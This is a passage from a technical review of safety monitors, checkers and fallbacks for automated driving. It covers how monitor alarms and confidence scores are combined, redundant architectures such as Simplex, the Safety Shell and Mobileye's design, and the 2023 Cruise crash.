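| The car reacts when | Missed faults, if independent | Missed faults, worst case | Minutes with a false alarm, if independent | Minutes with a false alarm, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor alarms | 0.1% | 10% | 2.97% | 3% |
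| Two monitors alarm | 2.8% | 15% | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| All three alarm | 27.1% | 30% | 0.0001% | 1% |

If an alarm from any one monitor is enough to report a fault, a fault goes unnoticed only when all three monitors miss it. The probability of this is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, if their misses are independent, but 10% if all three miss the same faults. False alarms can reach 1.8 an hour, compared with 0.6 for one monitor.

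The false alarms that a new monitor adds can outweigh the benefit of the extra faults it catches. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that two standard classifiers used as perception monitors reduced hazards no better than a random monitor. They also raised so many false alarms that the driving function would often have had to disengage. Under the "any alarm" rule, even a monitor that alarms at random will catch a few faults that the others miss, so a drop in missed faults does not by itself show that a new monitor is useful.

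*ReAP* (2026) reports results for two monitors on robots that handle objects. One recognises failures in camera images, and the other predicts risk from the robot's actions. With the control model OpenVLA, 75 of 150 runs failed. Both monitors raised an alarm in 41 of the failed runs, only one did in 21, and neither did in 13. Accepting an alarm from either monitor, rather than requiring both, therefore caught 62 failures instead of 41, but raised the number of successful runs with a false alarm from 6 to 21.

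The counts also show that the two monitors' misses were correlated. If the misses had been independent, at most about seven failures would have gone undetected, however the 21 single alarms were divided between the monitors. The actual number was 13. With a second control model, nine failures went undetected, compared with at most about four if the misses had been independent.

### Scenes that blind several monitors

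Monitors often depend on the same sensors and training data as the module they check. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a simulation in which a deer crossed the road in front of a car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and a test comparing them raised an alarm. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres, neither the camera nor the lidar detected the deer, so the alarm stopped because their outputs agreed.

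All four monitors in the first table could fail at such a moment. The camera and lidar lists match because both lack the deer. The monitors have no forecast of the deer to test, and the plan keeps its distance from every listed object. The novelty score may also be low if it uses features from the same camera network, which may encode the deer as ordinary roadside vegetation.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of shared weakness in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a monitor that reads a driving model's internal data and estimates whether the planned path will come within a metre of another road user. Across the four driving models they tested, 10.6% to 20.7% of such conflicts involved an object the model had not detected. When set to flag 10% of safe moments, the monitor caught a smaller share of these conflicts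 than of conflicts with detected objects for all four models.

As with redundant channels, a few cases that are hard for every monitor can account for most of the combined miss rate. If three monitors each miss 10% of faults independently, together they miss only 0.1%. But if 5% of faults occur in scenes where none of the three can detect them, together they miss at least 5%, or 50 times as many, even if each alone still misses only 10%.

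### Composing confidence in assumptions

A monitor that is 89% confident and one that is 10% confident may produce the same alarm, so combining only alarms discards information. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines the confidence values instead.

Engineers first prove the system safe under stated assumptions and write a logical formula that is sufficient for the proof to apply. For a car, it might be

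$$\psi = (A_{\text{camera}} \text{ or } A_{\text{lidar}}) \text{ and } A_{\text{forecast}}$$

where each $A$ states that the sensor or forecast in question is accurate enough.

They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that assumptions rated at 90% hold 90% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues use Platt scaling, which replaces a raw confidence $m$ with

$$m' = \frac{1}{1+\exp(c\,L(m)+d)}, \qquad L(m)=\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

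Engineers fit $c$ and $d$ to labelled data, and can penalise overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution when they do. With $c=-0.5$ and $d=0$, an overconfident 0.99 becomes 0.91.

Finally, a composition function combines the separate confidences into one confidence for the whole formula. Ruchkin and colleagues compare five functions for assumptions joined by "and". The examples use confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90.

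- The product is 0.77.
- A weighted average gives more weight to monitors whose outputs vary less. With equal weights, it is 0.92.
- The power product raises the product to the power of the number of monitors, which gives 0.46.
- Logistic regression learns from joint data how to weight the monitors.
- A Bayesian estimator also learns from joint data, and updates its confidence at each time step.

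If the three confidences are the true probabilities at that moment, the probability that all three assumptions hold is between 0.75 and 0.90. It is 0.75 if no two assumptions are ever violated together, and 0.90 if the violations overlap as much as possible. The average is therefore too high and the power product too low, regardless of how the violations depend on each other. The product lies inside the range but is exact only in special cases, such as when the violations are independent.

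Ruchkin and colleagues call the independence assumption conservative unless the violations have a shared cause. For assumptions joined by "and", the reverse seems to be true. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.90 and always fail together, the probability that both hold is also 0.90, while the product gives a more cautious 0.81. A shared cause is dangerous for assumptions joined by "or", as with redundant channels.

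Calibrating each monitor separately does not even ensure that the true value lies between 0.75 and 0.90. Suppose the first monitor reports 0.95 at 100 moments and its assumption is false at five of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. The other two monitors might both report 0.90 at only ten of these moments, including all five where the first assumption is false. The first assumption then holds at only five of the ten moments when the three values appear together. The method rules this out by assuming that, once a monitor's own output is known, the combined confidence gives no further information about whether that monitor's assumption holds.

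### How large the error can be

For a monitor $M$ of an assumption $A$, Ruchkin and colleagues define an expected calibration error and a conservative calibration error, which measures overconfidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=E\big[\,|P(A\mid M)-M|\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{CCE}=\max_p\big[\,p-P(A\mid M=p)\,\big]$$

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be limits on the largest calibration error of two monitors at any confidence level. For their product,

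$$\mathrm{ECE}\le\max\Big[4e_1e_2,\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(M_1)\mathrm{Var}(M_2)}+e_1+e_2+e_1e_2\Big]$$

The proof requires that the two assumptions are independent given the combined confidence, and that conditioning on this confidence does not increase either monitor's variance. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is always at least 0.5, so it guarantees very little.

A separate bound limits the product's overconfidence. If the combined confidence is $x$, both assumptions hold with probability at least $(x-e_1)(x-e_2)$, where negative factors count as zero. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors ($e_1 = e_2 = 0$), a combined confidence of 0.80 therefore guarantees only a 0.64 probability that both assumptions hold.

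Confidence in the assumptions can differ from confidence in safety because a system can remain safe by luck after an assumption fails. The expected error with respect to safety is at most the sum of three terms: the calibration error of the combined monitor, the probability that a run is outside the model but safe, and the probability that a run is within the model and safe but violates the assumptions. Using confidence in the assumptions as confidence in safety does not increase overconfidence, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the formula is true.

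### A mountain car and an underwater vehicle

In the first experiment, a simulated car with a weak engine had to climb a hill within 110 time steps in each of 2,002 runs. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor errors were within the range covered by the proof. The other tested whether recent motion matched the model, which was wrong whenever the simulator used a steeper hill.

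The second experiment used a detailed simulator of an underwater vehicle. A moment counted as safe if the vehicle stayed between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. In a third of the 194 runs, a fin could get stuck. The table shows how well each method predicted safety. "Ranking" is the probability that a safe moment receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

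| Method | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: ranking | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Power product | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
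| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimator | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Every combination ranked moments better than either monitor alone, but only the product and logistic regression were at least as well calibrated as the better monitor in both experiments. The Bayesian estimator ranked moments best in the underwater experiment, but in one range of confidence it overstated the mountain car's safety by 57 percentage points.

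Penalising overconfidence more heavily lowered the product's CCE from 0.18 to −0.08 in the underwater case, although its ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.31. It hardly changed the mountain car's CCE, because the second monitor became less cautious at confidences above 90%.

The theoretical bound was much higher than the measured values. The mountain car's monitors had maximum errors of 0.16 and 0.32 for their own assumptions, so the bound on the product's ECE is at least 0.53, but the measured ECE was 0.09.

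Neither experiment included other road users or a network that detects objects in images. Both had only two assumptions, the most that the bounds cover. Calibration and test data were random halves of the same recordings, so there was no distribution shift. Ruchkin and colleagues also grouped confidences into ten bins, which puts 0.91 and 0.9999 together, although near a school crossing 0.91 is a reason to stop and 0.9999 may be a reason to continue. By the 3/p rule, showing that an assumption rated at 0.9999 holds that often takes about 30,000 independent moments without a violation.

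### Locating the faulty module

A low combined confidence does not show which part has failed. In their work on Apollo, Antonante and colleagues use diagnostic graphs to identify the failed part. Each graph has nodes for possible faults, such as "the camera missed an object", and nodes for tests. Lines connect each test to the faults it can detect.

Suppose the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, which agree with each other. A single fault in the camera would explain this, as would two identical faults, one in the lidar and one in the radar. The simplest algorithm chooses the smallest set of faults that explains the test results.

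The number of faults such an algorithm can identify depends on how reliable the tests are. The graph for Apollo's obstacle detection has 16 possible faults and 18 tests. If every test fails whenever one of its faults is present, the algorithm can always identify up to five simultaneous faults. If a test may also pass when all its faults are present, as when two detectors miss the same object, the number falls to three. If a test may pass when any of its faults is present, the number falls to zero.

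A probabilistic version lets each fault $i$ trigger a test with probability $p_{d,i}$ when present and $p_{a,i}$ when absent:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1-p_{d,i})^{f_i}(1-p_{a,i})^{1-f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the fault is present and 0 if not. With a $p_d$ of 0.9 and a $p_a$ of 0.05, a test that compares two sensors fails in 90.5% of cases when one sensor is faulty and in 99% when both are. If both sensors miss the same pedestrian, however, the real test will probably pass. This formula is therefore most confident in the test exactly where a shared error would defeat it. The framework allows other formulas that could represent such errors, but engineers would need data on how often they occur.

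In ten kinds of simulated scenario, the probabilistic method correctly labelled 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent. With 16 labels at each check, that is about one mistake per check. A simple rule that always attributes faults to the sensor ranked less reliable in a fixed order reached 92.4%. For detecting whether anything was wrong, raising an alarm whenever any test failed was correct in 89% of cases, compared with 77% for the probabilistic method. The graph is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for deciding whether to raise an alarm. The test set had only 165 cases, all from the same kinds of scenario as the training data.

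### Judging an error by its effect on the plan

Many perception errors are harmless, such as a missed parked car far from the planned path. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore compare the reported scene with a plausible alternative, for example one that includes an obstacle seen only by the radar. Let $A$ be the risk of the plan in the reported scene, $B$ the risk in the alternative scene and $\theta$ the highest acceptable risk. The monitor estimates

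$$P(B>\theta \mid A\le\theta)$$

If the risk is acceptable in 95 of 100 predicted futures of the reported scene, and too high in the alternative scene for 57 of those 95, the result is 57/95, or 0.6. The two risks are linked because the two scenes are mostly the same, so the method uses a copula, a function that describes how two quantities vary together. It also calculates how far the estimate may be from the true value. The alternatives must include the real scene, so at least one part of perception must be right.

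This calculation was too slow to use in a moving car. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a network called SPARQ to approximate it. They deleted a road user from recorded Las Vegas traffic, had a planner make a plan without it, then restored the road user and scored the plan. SPARQ learned to predict whether the plan was safe, risky or critical from the incomplete scene, the plan, and the position and speed of the missing road user.

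SPARQ recognised 92% of critical plans, and 72% of its warnings were correct. A more cautious method, which rejects any plan that enters the area the missing vehicle could reach, recognised 99% of critical plans, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. SPARQ evaluated about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds, fast enough to run 42 times a second.

On the road, SPARQ needs another monitor to detect the missing road user and estimate their position. The tests supplied this information. If that monitor detects 80% of dangerous misses and SPARQ classifies 92% of those as critical, together they catch about 74% of dangerous misses. A diagnostic graph could supply the information, but only for an object that at least one sensor has detected.

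*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) combines data from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control using a trained network instead of a chosen formula. The network estimates whether the car will collide within three seconds. When it raised false alarms on 5% of safe images, it caught 15.2 percentage points more of the dangerous images than the best existing method in one simulated scenario, and 23.8 points more in another. The network can learn relations between modules that nobody wrote down. But it learned them for one version of Apollo, so a developer who replaces a module has to test the monitor again and may have to retrain it.

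### Delay and repeated alarms

A correct alarm can come too late. The deer simulation left enough time, since the first alarm came 7.2 seconds before the collision and the car could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. But in the van example, with a car at 30 km/h, perception has only 0.64 seconds. A monitor that runs every 0.3 seconds and waits for three alarms in a row, to filter out false ones, may take 0.9 seconds, which is too long. Monitors that test forecasts have a further delay, because they can check a two-second forecast only after two seconds. Cheng and colleagues note that their three-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

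Frequent checks also produce many alarms even when the error rate is small. Ten checks a second with a false-alarm rate of 5% produce 1,800 alarms per hour of safe driving. Most of these alarms will come in runs, since one confusing object can trigger dozens. Xiong and colleagues therefore count a run of consecutive alarms as one event, and a run of dangerous plans as one episode.

When Xiong and colleagues allowed one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor detected between 34% and 54% of episodes, depending on the driving model. Detecting 71% to 84% required allowing one every 30 seconds. The driving models entered a new episode every 26 to 45 seconds in this test, which replayed recordings and did not let the models steer. A road vehicle would need a far lower false-alarm rate, perhaps one an hour, but 50 minutes of test data was too little to measure that.

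### When calibration no longer holds

A calibrated confidence depends on how often faults occurred in the calibration data. Suppose a consistency test passes in 99% of moments when perception is correct and in 20% of moments when it is faulty. If perception is faulty 1% of the time, the probability that it is correct after a pass is 99.8%. In fog, perception might be faulty 20% of the time, which lowers this probability to 95%. If fog also makes the sensors fail in the same way, so that the test passes in 80% of faulty moments, the probability is only 83%, although the monitor would still report 99.8%.

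A composition function passes such errors on. If the novelty monitor detects the fog, engineers could lower the other confidences, but they would need data from fog to know by how much. They would also need a separate allowance for changes that the novelty monitor misses. Chakraborty and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. Cheng and colleagues search in simulation for scenes that their monitor misjudges and retrain it on them. This improves performance on such scenes, but each retraining changes the monitor, so the old calibration no longer applies.

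### The missing theorem

For a safety case, engineers would like to calculate a limit $\varepsilon$ such that

$$P(\text{a dangerous fault occurs in an hour and no alarm comes in time}) \le \varepsilon$$

together with a limit on false alarms per hour. The calculation would have to cover more than two monitors with different kinds of output, errors that are linked between monitors and over time, and a car whose reactions change what the monitors see next.

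Existing results each cover part of this problem. Vovk and Wang's rules allow any dependence between monitors, but limit false alarms only at a single moment. Ruchkin and colleagues bound the calibration error of two monitors under independence assumptions they have not proved for their own experiments. Without any assumption about dependence, engineers know only that a group of monitors that raises an alarm whenever any member does will miss no more faults than its best member. A useful theorem would have to improve on that guarantee under conditions developers can test. None appears to exist, and newer combinations such as EvoEye rely on measured performance.

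Developers can directly measure how often the whole group of monitors misses a fault. By the 3/p rule, showing that one monitor misses fewer than 10% of faults takes about 30 faults without a miss, and showing that the group misses fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000. A simulator can inject that many in a reasonable time. It is harder to choose faults that resemble the ones the car will meet, including those in scenes that blind every monitor at once.

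## Adding a checker and a fallback to the planner

An alarm from a monitor helps only if the car can then do something safe. Developers can therefore add a checker and a fallback to the planner. The checker tests each path the planner proposes and can reject it. The fallback, which may be a second planner or a single manoeuvre such as braking to a stop, takes over after a rejection. If engineers can verify the checker and the fallback, the car can stay safe even when the learned planner makes mistakes.

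The idea comes from control engineering, where Lui Sha and others had developed it by 1999 under the name Simplex. A high-performance controller runs until the system approaches an unsafe state, and a simple decision module then switches to a safety controller. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers use Simplex for tasks such as stability control in aircraft, but that nobody has yet built a safety controller that can do everything a car needs without essentially duplicating its driving software. Fallbacks for cars therefore usually only have to bring the car to a safe state.

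### One cycle of checking

Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a broken-down vehicle that its main perception has missed. The checker has its own lidar detector, which reports the vehicle. Every 0.1 seconds, the system goes through three steps:

1. The planner proposes a path, in this case to continue at the same speed.
2. The checker calculates what would happen if the car followed this path for one more cycle and the fallback then took over.
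3. If the car would still be safe, it follows the proposed path for one cycle. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately.

The fallback brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so the car needs 16.6 metres to stop. It covers 1.4 metres per cycle. When the car is 20 metres from the vehicle, the checker accepts the path because the car would still be 18.6 metres away a cycle later. After two cycles, the car is 17.2 metres away. Another cycle would leave only 15.8 metres, so the checker rejects the path, and the car stops about 70 centimetres short of the vehicle.

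In general, let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback avoids a collision, and let $f(x,u)$ be the state one cycle after the car takes action $u$ in state $x$. The checker accepts $u$ only if

$$f(x,u) \in R$$

A car that starts in $R$ then stays in $R$ by induction, whatever the planner proposes.

This guarantee holds only if the checker detects the hazard, it switches in time, and the fallback is safe from the car's current state. If the lidar detector also misses the broken-down vehicle, the checker accepts every path and the car hits the vehicle at 50 km/h. If the detector first reports it at 15 metres, the checker rejects the path at once, but the car still hits the vehicle at 17 km/h. On a wet road, the car may be able to brake at only 4 metres per second squared. A checker that still assumes 7 would again switch only at 17.2 metres, and the car would hit the vehicle at 32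 km/h.

Braking may also be the wrong fallback. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safety Shell* that stopping in the fast lane of a highway or on a railway crossing is not safe. Needless rejections are therefore a hazard too. To meet the earlier example's limit of one needless emergency stop per 100,000 hours, a checker that runs ten times a second could wrongly reject only one path in 3.6 billion.

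### When the checker shares the planner's blind spot

Checks can prevent many planning errors. In simulations reported in *SafetyNet* (2021), adding a fallback layer to a learned planner reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but cases of overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. The main reasons for rejecting a path included leaving the drivable surface and hitting another road user's predicted position.

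The main objection to a checker is that if it uses the same perception output as the planner, it repeats the same perception errors. If perception misses a pedestrian behind a van, she is missing from both the planner's and the checker's object lists. Hanselaar and colleagues write that a certifiably safe path is safe only with respect to the objects the system has observed.

Engineers usually respond by giving the checker separate sensing. The factory emergency braking that Uber switched off in Tempe was a checker of this kind. But a detector simple enough to verify may miss objects that a learned network would find. If the checker uses a network as complex as the main one, engineers can't verify it either.

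*Certified Control* proposes keeping the checker small by requiring the main system to support each proposed action with a certificate, which the checker tests against sensor data. The paper evaluates this for lidar obstacle detection and camera-based lane following, in simulation and on a physical model racecar. Bansal and colleagues note that a missing or faulty certificate can cause a needless intervention.

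### A simple obstacle detector with known limits

Synergistic Redundancy uses a less capable detector because its limits are known. Bansal and colleagues added a safety layer to the Apollo driving software. The layer uses Depth Clustering, which finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar points without using a neural network or classifying the obstacles. If Depth Clustering detects an obstacle that is missing from Apollo's obstacle list, and the car could hit that obstacle within the time it needs to stop, the safety layer applies the emergency brake.

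For the lidar in their simulation, the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$, both in metres, if

$$y \ge 0.037x - 0.034$$

The back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, is therefore certain to be detected within 21.2 metres. Subtracting a margin of 0.1 metres leaves a stopping distance $D$ of 21.1 metres. With a braking rate $a$ and a computing delay $L$, the highest safe speed is

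$$v_{\max} = -aL + \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD}$$

With $a$ at 7.5 metres per second squared and $L$ at 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h). For an obstacle only 30 centimetres high, the same formulas give 41 km/h. In tests of the software, detection and fault handling took up to 0.048 seconds, almost five times the assumed delay. This would lower the 64 km/h limit by only about 1 km/h.

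Bansal and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead of a simulated car and injected faults to simulate Apollo failing to detect it. At speeds below the limit, the outcomes were the same as when the car braked from the start of the run. Above the limit, the car sometimes stopped in time, but this was not guaranteed.

Harm can still occur if Apollo misses an obstacle that also falls outside the detector's guarantee. The obstacle may be too low or narrower than the gap between lidar beams, or fog may weaken the lidar so much that the guarantee no longer covers ordinary vehicles. By the paper's rule of thumb, the car would have to cut its maximum speed to a tenth in dense fog, or about 6 km/h here.

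The other kind needs only one failure, in the planner. If Apollo detects an obstacle but plans a path into it, the safety layer does not intervene, because it checks only whether Apollo has detected the obstacle. In Bansal and colleagues' example, a deer jumps in front of the car, and the safety layer releases the brakes once Apollo detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. They justify this by saying that swerving could be worse and that the safety layer cannot compare paths. A separate check of the planner's path would have to cover this case.

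### Several complete systems that check each other

The Safety Shell replaces the simple fallback with other complete driving systems. Each system, or channel, has its own perception and planner, although channels may share some sensors. An arbiter tests every channel's path against every channel's view of the surroundings. It then calculates how long the car could follow each path before needing an emergency manoeuvre. Hanselaar and colleagues call this the last safe intervention time.

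In one simulation, channel 1 placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while channel 2 placed her close to it and predicted that she would cross. Based on channel 2's view, channel 1's path would become too risky in 1.8 seconds, and the last safe moment to intervene was 1.6 seconds away. The arbiter waited to give channel 1 a chance to correct itself. One cycle later, only 1.5 seconds were left, the threshold for switching to channel 2. The car slowed and continued without an emergency stop.

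To choose such a threshold, engineers can start from comfort. If the emergency fallback brakes at $a_L$ and an alternative channel should not have to brake harder than $a_i$, the switch has to happen earlier than the last safe moment by

$$\frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_i}-\frac{1}{a_L}\right)$$

At 20 metres per second, with an $a_L$ of 8 and an $a_i$ of 3.5 metres per second squared, this is 1.6 seconds.

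Hanselaar and colleagues compared several designs in simulations at 8 to 25 metres per second. The table shows the tests in which, throughout the run, perception missed either a pedestrian in the car's lane or an oncoming vehicle. "Arrived" means the car reached its destination within a reasonable time.

| Design | One channel misses it: collisions | One channel misses it: arrived | Two channels miss it: collisions | Two channels miss it: arrived |
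|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Separate perception for the checker, emergency braking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Planner avoids obstacles from both perception systems | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two extra perception systems, one planner | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

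These percentages are extreme because the faults were scripted. They show which combinations of failures each design tolerates, but not how often those combinations occur. The third channel never failed in these tests. If all three had missed the same object, the car would have hit it. By contrast, when two planners proposed dangerous paths but perception was correct, every design with a checker avoided a collision.

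In further tests, the second channel detected the object only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before the expected collision, which would be too late for braking alone to prevent a collision at 25 metres per second. A car braking from that speed at 8 metres per second squared needs 39 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.6 seconds.

When the second channel reported a pedestrian who wasn't there (a "ghost"), the design with simple emergency braking braked at 8 metres per second squared. For a ghost in the lane, the Safety Shell's peak braking averaged 0.2 metres per second squared, because its second channel could plan a path around the supposed pedestrian.

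The Safety Shell can still fail if every channel has the same blind spot or if no channel, including the emergency fallback, has a safe path left. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different the channels are, so they don't claim that the design covers every perception error.

### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a self-driving system should fail no more often than human drivers and should also avoid unreasonable risks. Mobileye relies partly on redundancy to meet the first aim. A majority vote among three systems works for a yes/no decision, such as whether to brake hard, but not when the systems report three different positions for the lane.

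Mobileye therefore gives the systems different roles. The Primary proposes a path or a lane position, and the Guardian checks whether the proposal is valid. The car uses the proposal if it passes this check and otherwise uses the output of the Fallback, another complete driving system. For a yes/no decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state a theorem about this design. If each system fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ and the failures are independent, the combined failure probability is of the order of $\varepsilon^2$. The reason is that a harmful result takes at least two failures:

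- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts its proposal.
- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian rejects its proposal, but the Fallback is wrong too.
- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects its proposal and the Fallback is wrong.

Adding the probabilities of these cases gives

$$\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) = 3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$$

If each system fails in one hour out of 1,000, the combination fails in about three hours out of a million. This assumes that the systems fail independently. With a correlation of 0.01 between each pair, the combination would fail about 11 times as often. Mobileye again relies on its separate camera and radar-lidar channels for this independence.

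The design also needs a way to find faults in the Fallback before the car relies on it. Suppose the Fallback develops a fault once every 1,000 hours, and each fault goes unnoticed for 100 hours because the car rarely uses the Fallback. It would then be faulty about 9% of the time, and the combination would fail roughly once in 5,000 hours instead of once in 330,000. Comparing the Fallback's output with the Primary's throughout every drive would reveal many such faults earlier.

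### Comparing four designs for a highway pilot

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a car that drives itself on highways. One uses voting, and the other three have a checker and a fallback.

| Design | How it chooses a path | What leads directly to an unsafe path |
|---|---|---|
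| Triple modular redundancy | Three channels vote | Two channels produce matching unsafe paths, or the only channel left is unsafe |
| Channel-wise checking | One checker tests the main planner and the fallback | The active planner is unsafe and the checker accepts its path |
| Layer-wise checking | The main planner and the fallback each have their own checker | The active planner is unsafe and its checker accepts the path |
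| AD-EYE | A checker sets limits for the main planner, and nothing checks the fallback | The main planner is unsafe and the limits are too loose, or the fallback is active and unsafe |

If a design cannot choose a path, for example because all its channels have stopped producing output, the car carries out a stop it has already planned.

In the model, each car starts in working order and ends in either a safe stop or an unsafe state. Complex components, such as planners and checkers, fail at a constant rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, and simple ones, such as voters, at $10^{-6}$. In the baseline, 87.5% of a complex component's failures are independent and the rest are common-cause failures. A failed component gives wrong output in 30% of cases and no output in the rest. The model assumes that the pre-planned stop succeeds 85% of the time and that the car is never repaired.

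Over 35,000 hours, layer-wise checking was the safest design, and AD-EYE was less safe than channel-wise checking. Voting was among the safer designs when working channels disagreed once per million hours, but it was the least safe when they disagreed once per 10,000 hours, because the car kept having to use its pre-planned stop. In the very long run, however, AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop, followed by channel-wise checking. Layer-wise checking was less likely to do so because it keeps the car driving after some failures, which gives further failures time to accumulate. The 35,000-hour result seems more relevant to a fleet that gets regular repairs.

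Common-cause failures did not change the ranking by mean time to failure. Drago and colleagues varied their share from 5% to 20%, and the proportions of safe and unsafe endings also stayed almost the same. The mean time to failure even rose with the share of common-cause failures. This follows from the way the model divides the failure rate. If $\lambda$ is the rate for one complex component and $q$ the independent share, a design with three such components has its first failure at a rate of

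$$3\lambda q + \lambda(1-q) = \lambda(1+2q)$$

With 5% common-cause failures, the first failure comes after about 34,000 hours on average. With 20%, it comes after about 38,000 hours. One shared event replaces several separate ones, so failures are less frequent but affect more components at once.

Shared perception errors can still be dangerous despite this result. The model applies the same share to every design, within a narrow range, and treats failures as random events in components. But a perception network can miss a pedestrian in fog without any component failing, and the fog can affect the checker at the same time. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of test drives in which such limitations of working systems caused 69% of the disengagements, while faults caused 14%.

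The pre-planned stop matters more in this model, especially for AD-EYE and channel-wise checking. In channel-wise checking, a silent checker is enough to trigger the stop. Independent failures that silence the checker occur about $6.1\times10^{-6}$ times per hour ($10^{-5}\times0.875\times0.7$). If 15% of the stops fail, these failures alone cause about $9\times10^{-7}$ unsafe outcomes per hour, close to the target of $10^{-6}$ crashes per hour in an earlier example. Drago and colleagues based their rates on preliminary estimates and working-group guidelines and have not checked the model against real systems, so the comparison is more useful than the absolute numbers.

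### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A fallback can also cause harm while working as designed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She was seriously injured.

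Cruise published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The system had detected a collision but classified it as an impact to the side of the car, so it pulled over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

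In terms of the three conditions, the system detected that something had happened and responded quickly, but the fallback was not safe from the car's actual state. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact, since a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but with a person under the car, any movement was dangerous. A checker that tested the pull-over path against the tracked objects would have accepted the path, because the person was not among those objects.

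The highway study uses the same probability of success for the pre-planned stop, whatever triggered it. But in San Francisco, the collision that triggered the fallback also put the pedestrian where the system failed to track her. Engineers therefore need to test fallbacks in the situations that trigger them, including collisions the system has misclassified. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed their software to keep them stationary after certain collisions.

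## Assuring a driving model trained end to end

A checker can assess a path without information about how the planner produced it. Most of the other methods need intermediate outputs, such as an object list to compare with labels or a forecast to surround with a margin, and an end-to-end driving model may produce neither. Marco Pavone, who leads research on autonomous vehicles at the chip maker NVIDIA, said that systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Companies use the term "end-to-end" for quite different systems, so how much of the modular argument still applies depends on the design.

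### Three designs

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system end-to-end if its developers optimise everything between the inputs and the driving output for the final driving task. This definition includes systems with intermediate outputs that people can read.

In the narrowest design, a single network takes in sensor data and outputs only a steering command or a path. PilotNet, an early example, learned from human drivers to steer a car on real roads using camera images.

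Other systems consist of modules that developers train together. The modules pass each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned, but they also output objects and maps that engineers can read. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's driving software this way. Even Wayve, a British company known for promoting one large network, has a readable output. The journalist Norihiko Shirouzu reports that its system produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation.

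Vision-language-action models also write out their reasoning. NVIDIA's Alpamayo receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", and generates a path for the next few seconds.

| Earlier step | Single network | Jointly trained modules | Model with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts between modules | No interface to write them for | Possible, but the path may bypass the readable outputs | Possible, but the path may bypass the text |
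| Tests of perception and prediction | Not possible directly | Possible, and useful for a checker | Possible for whatever the text mentions |
| Calculating a crash rate from module errors | Not possible | Valid only if the path depends on the tested outputs | Valid only if the path depends on the text |
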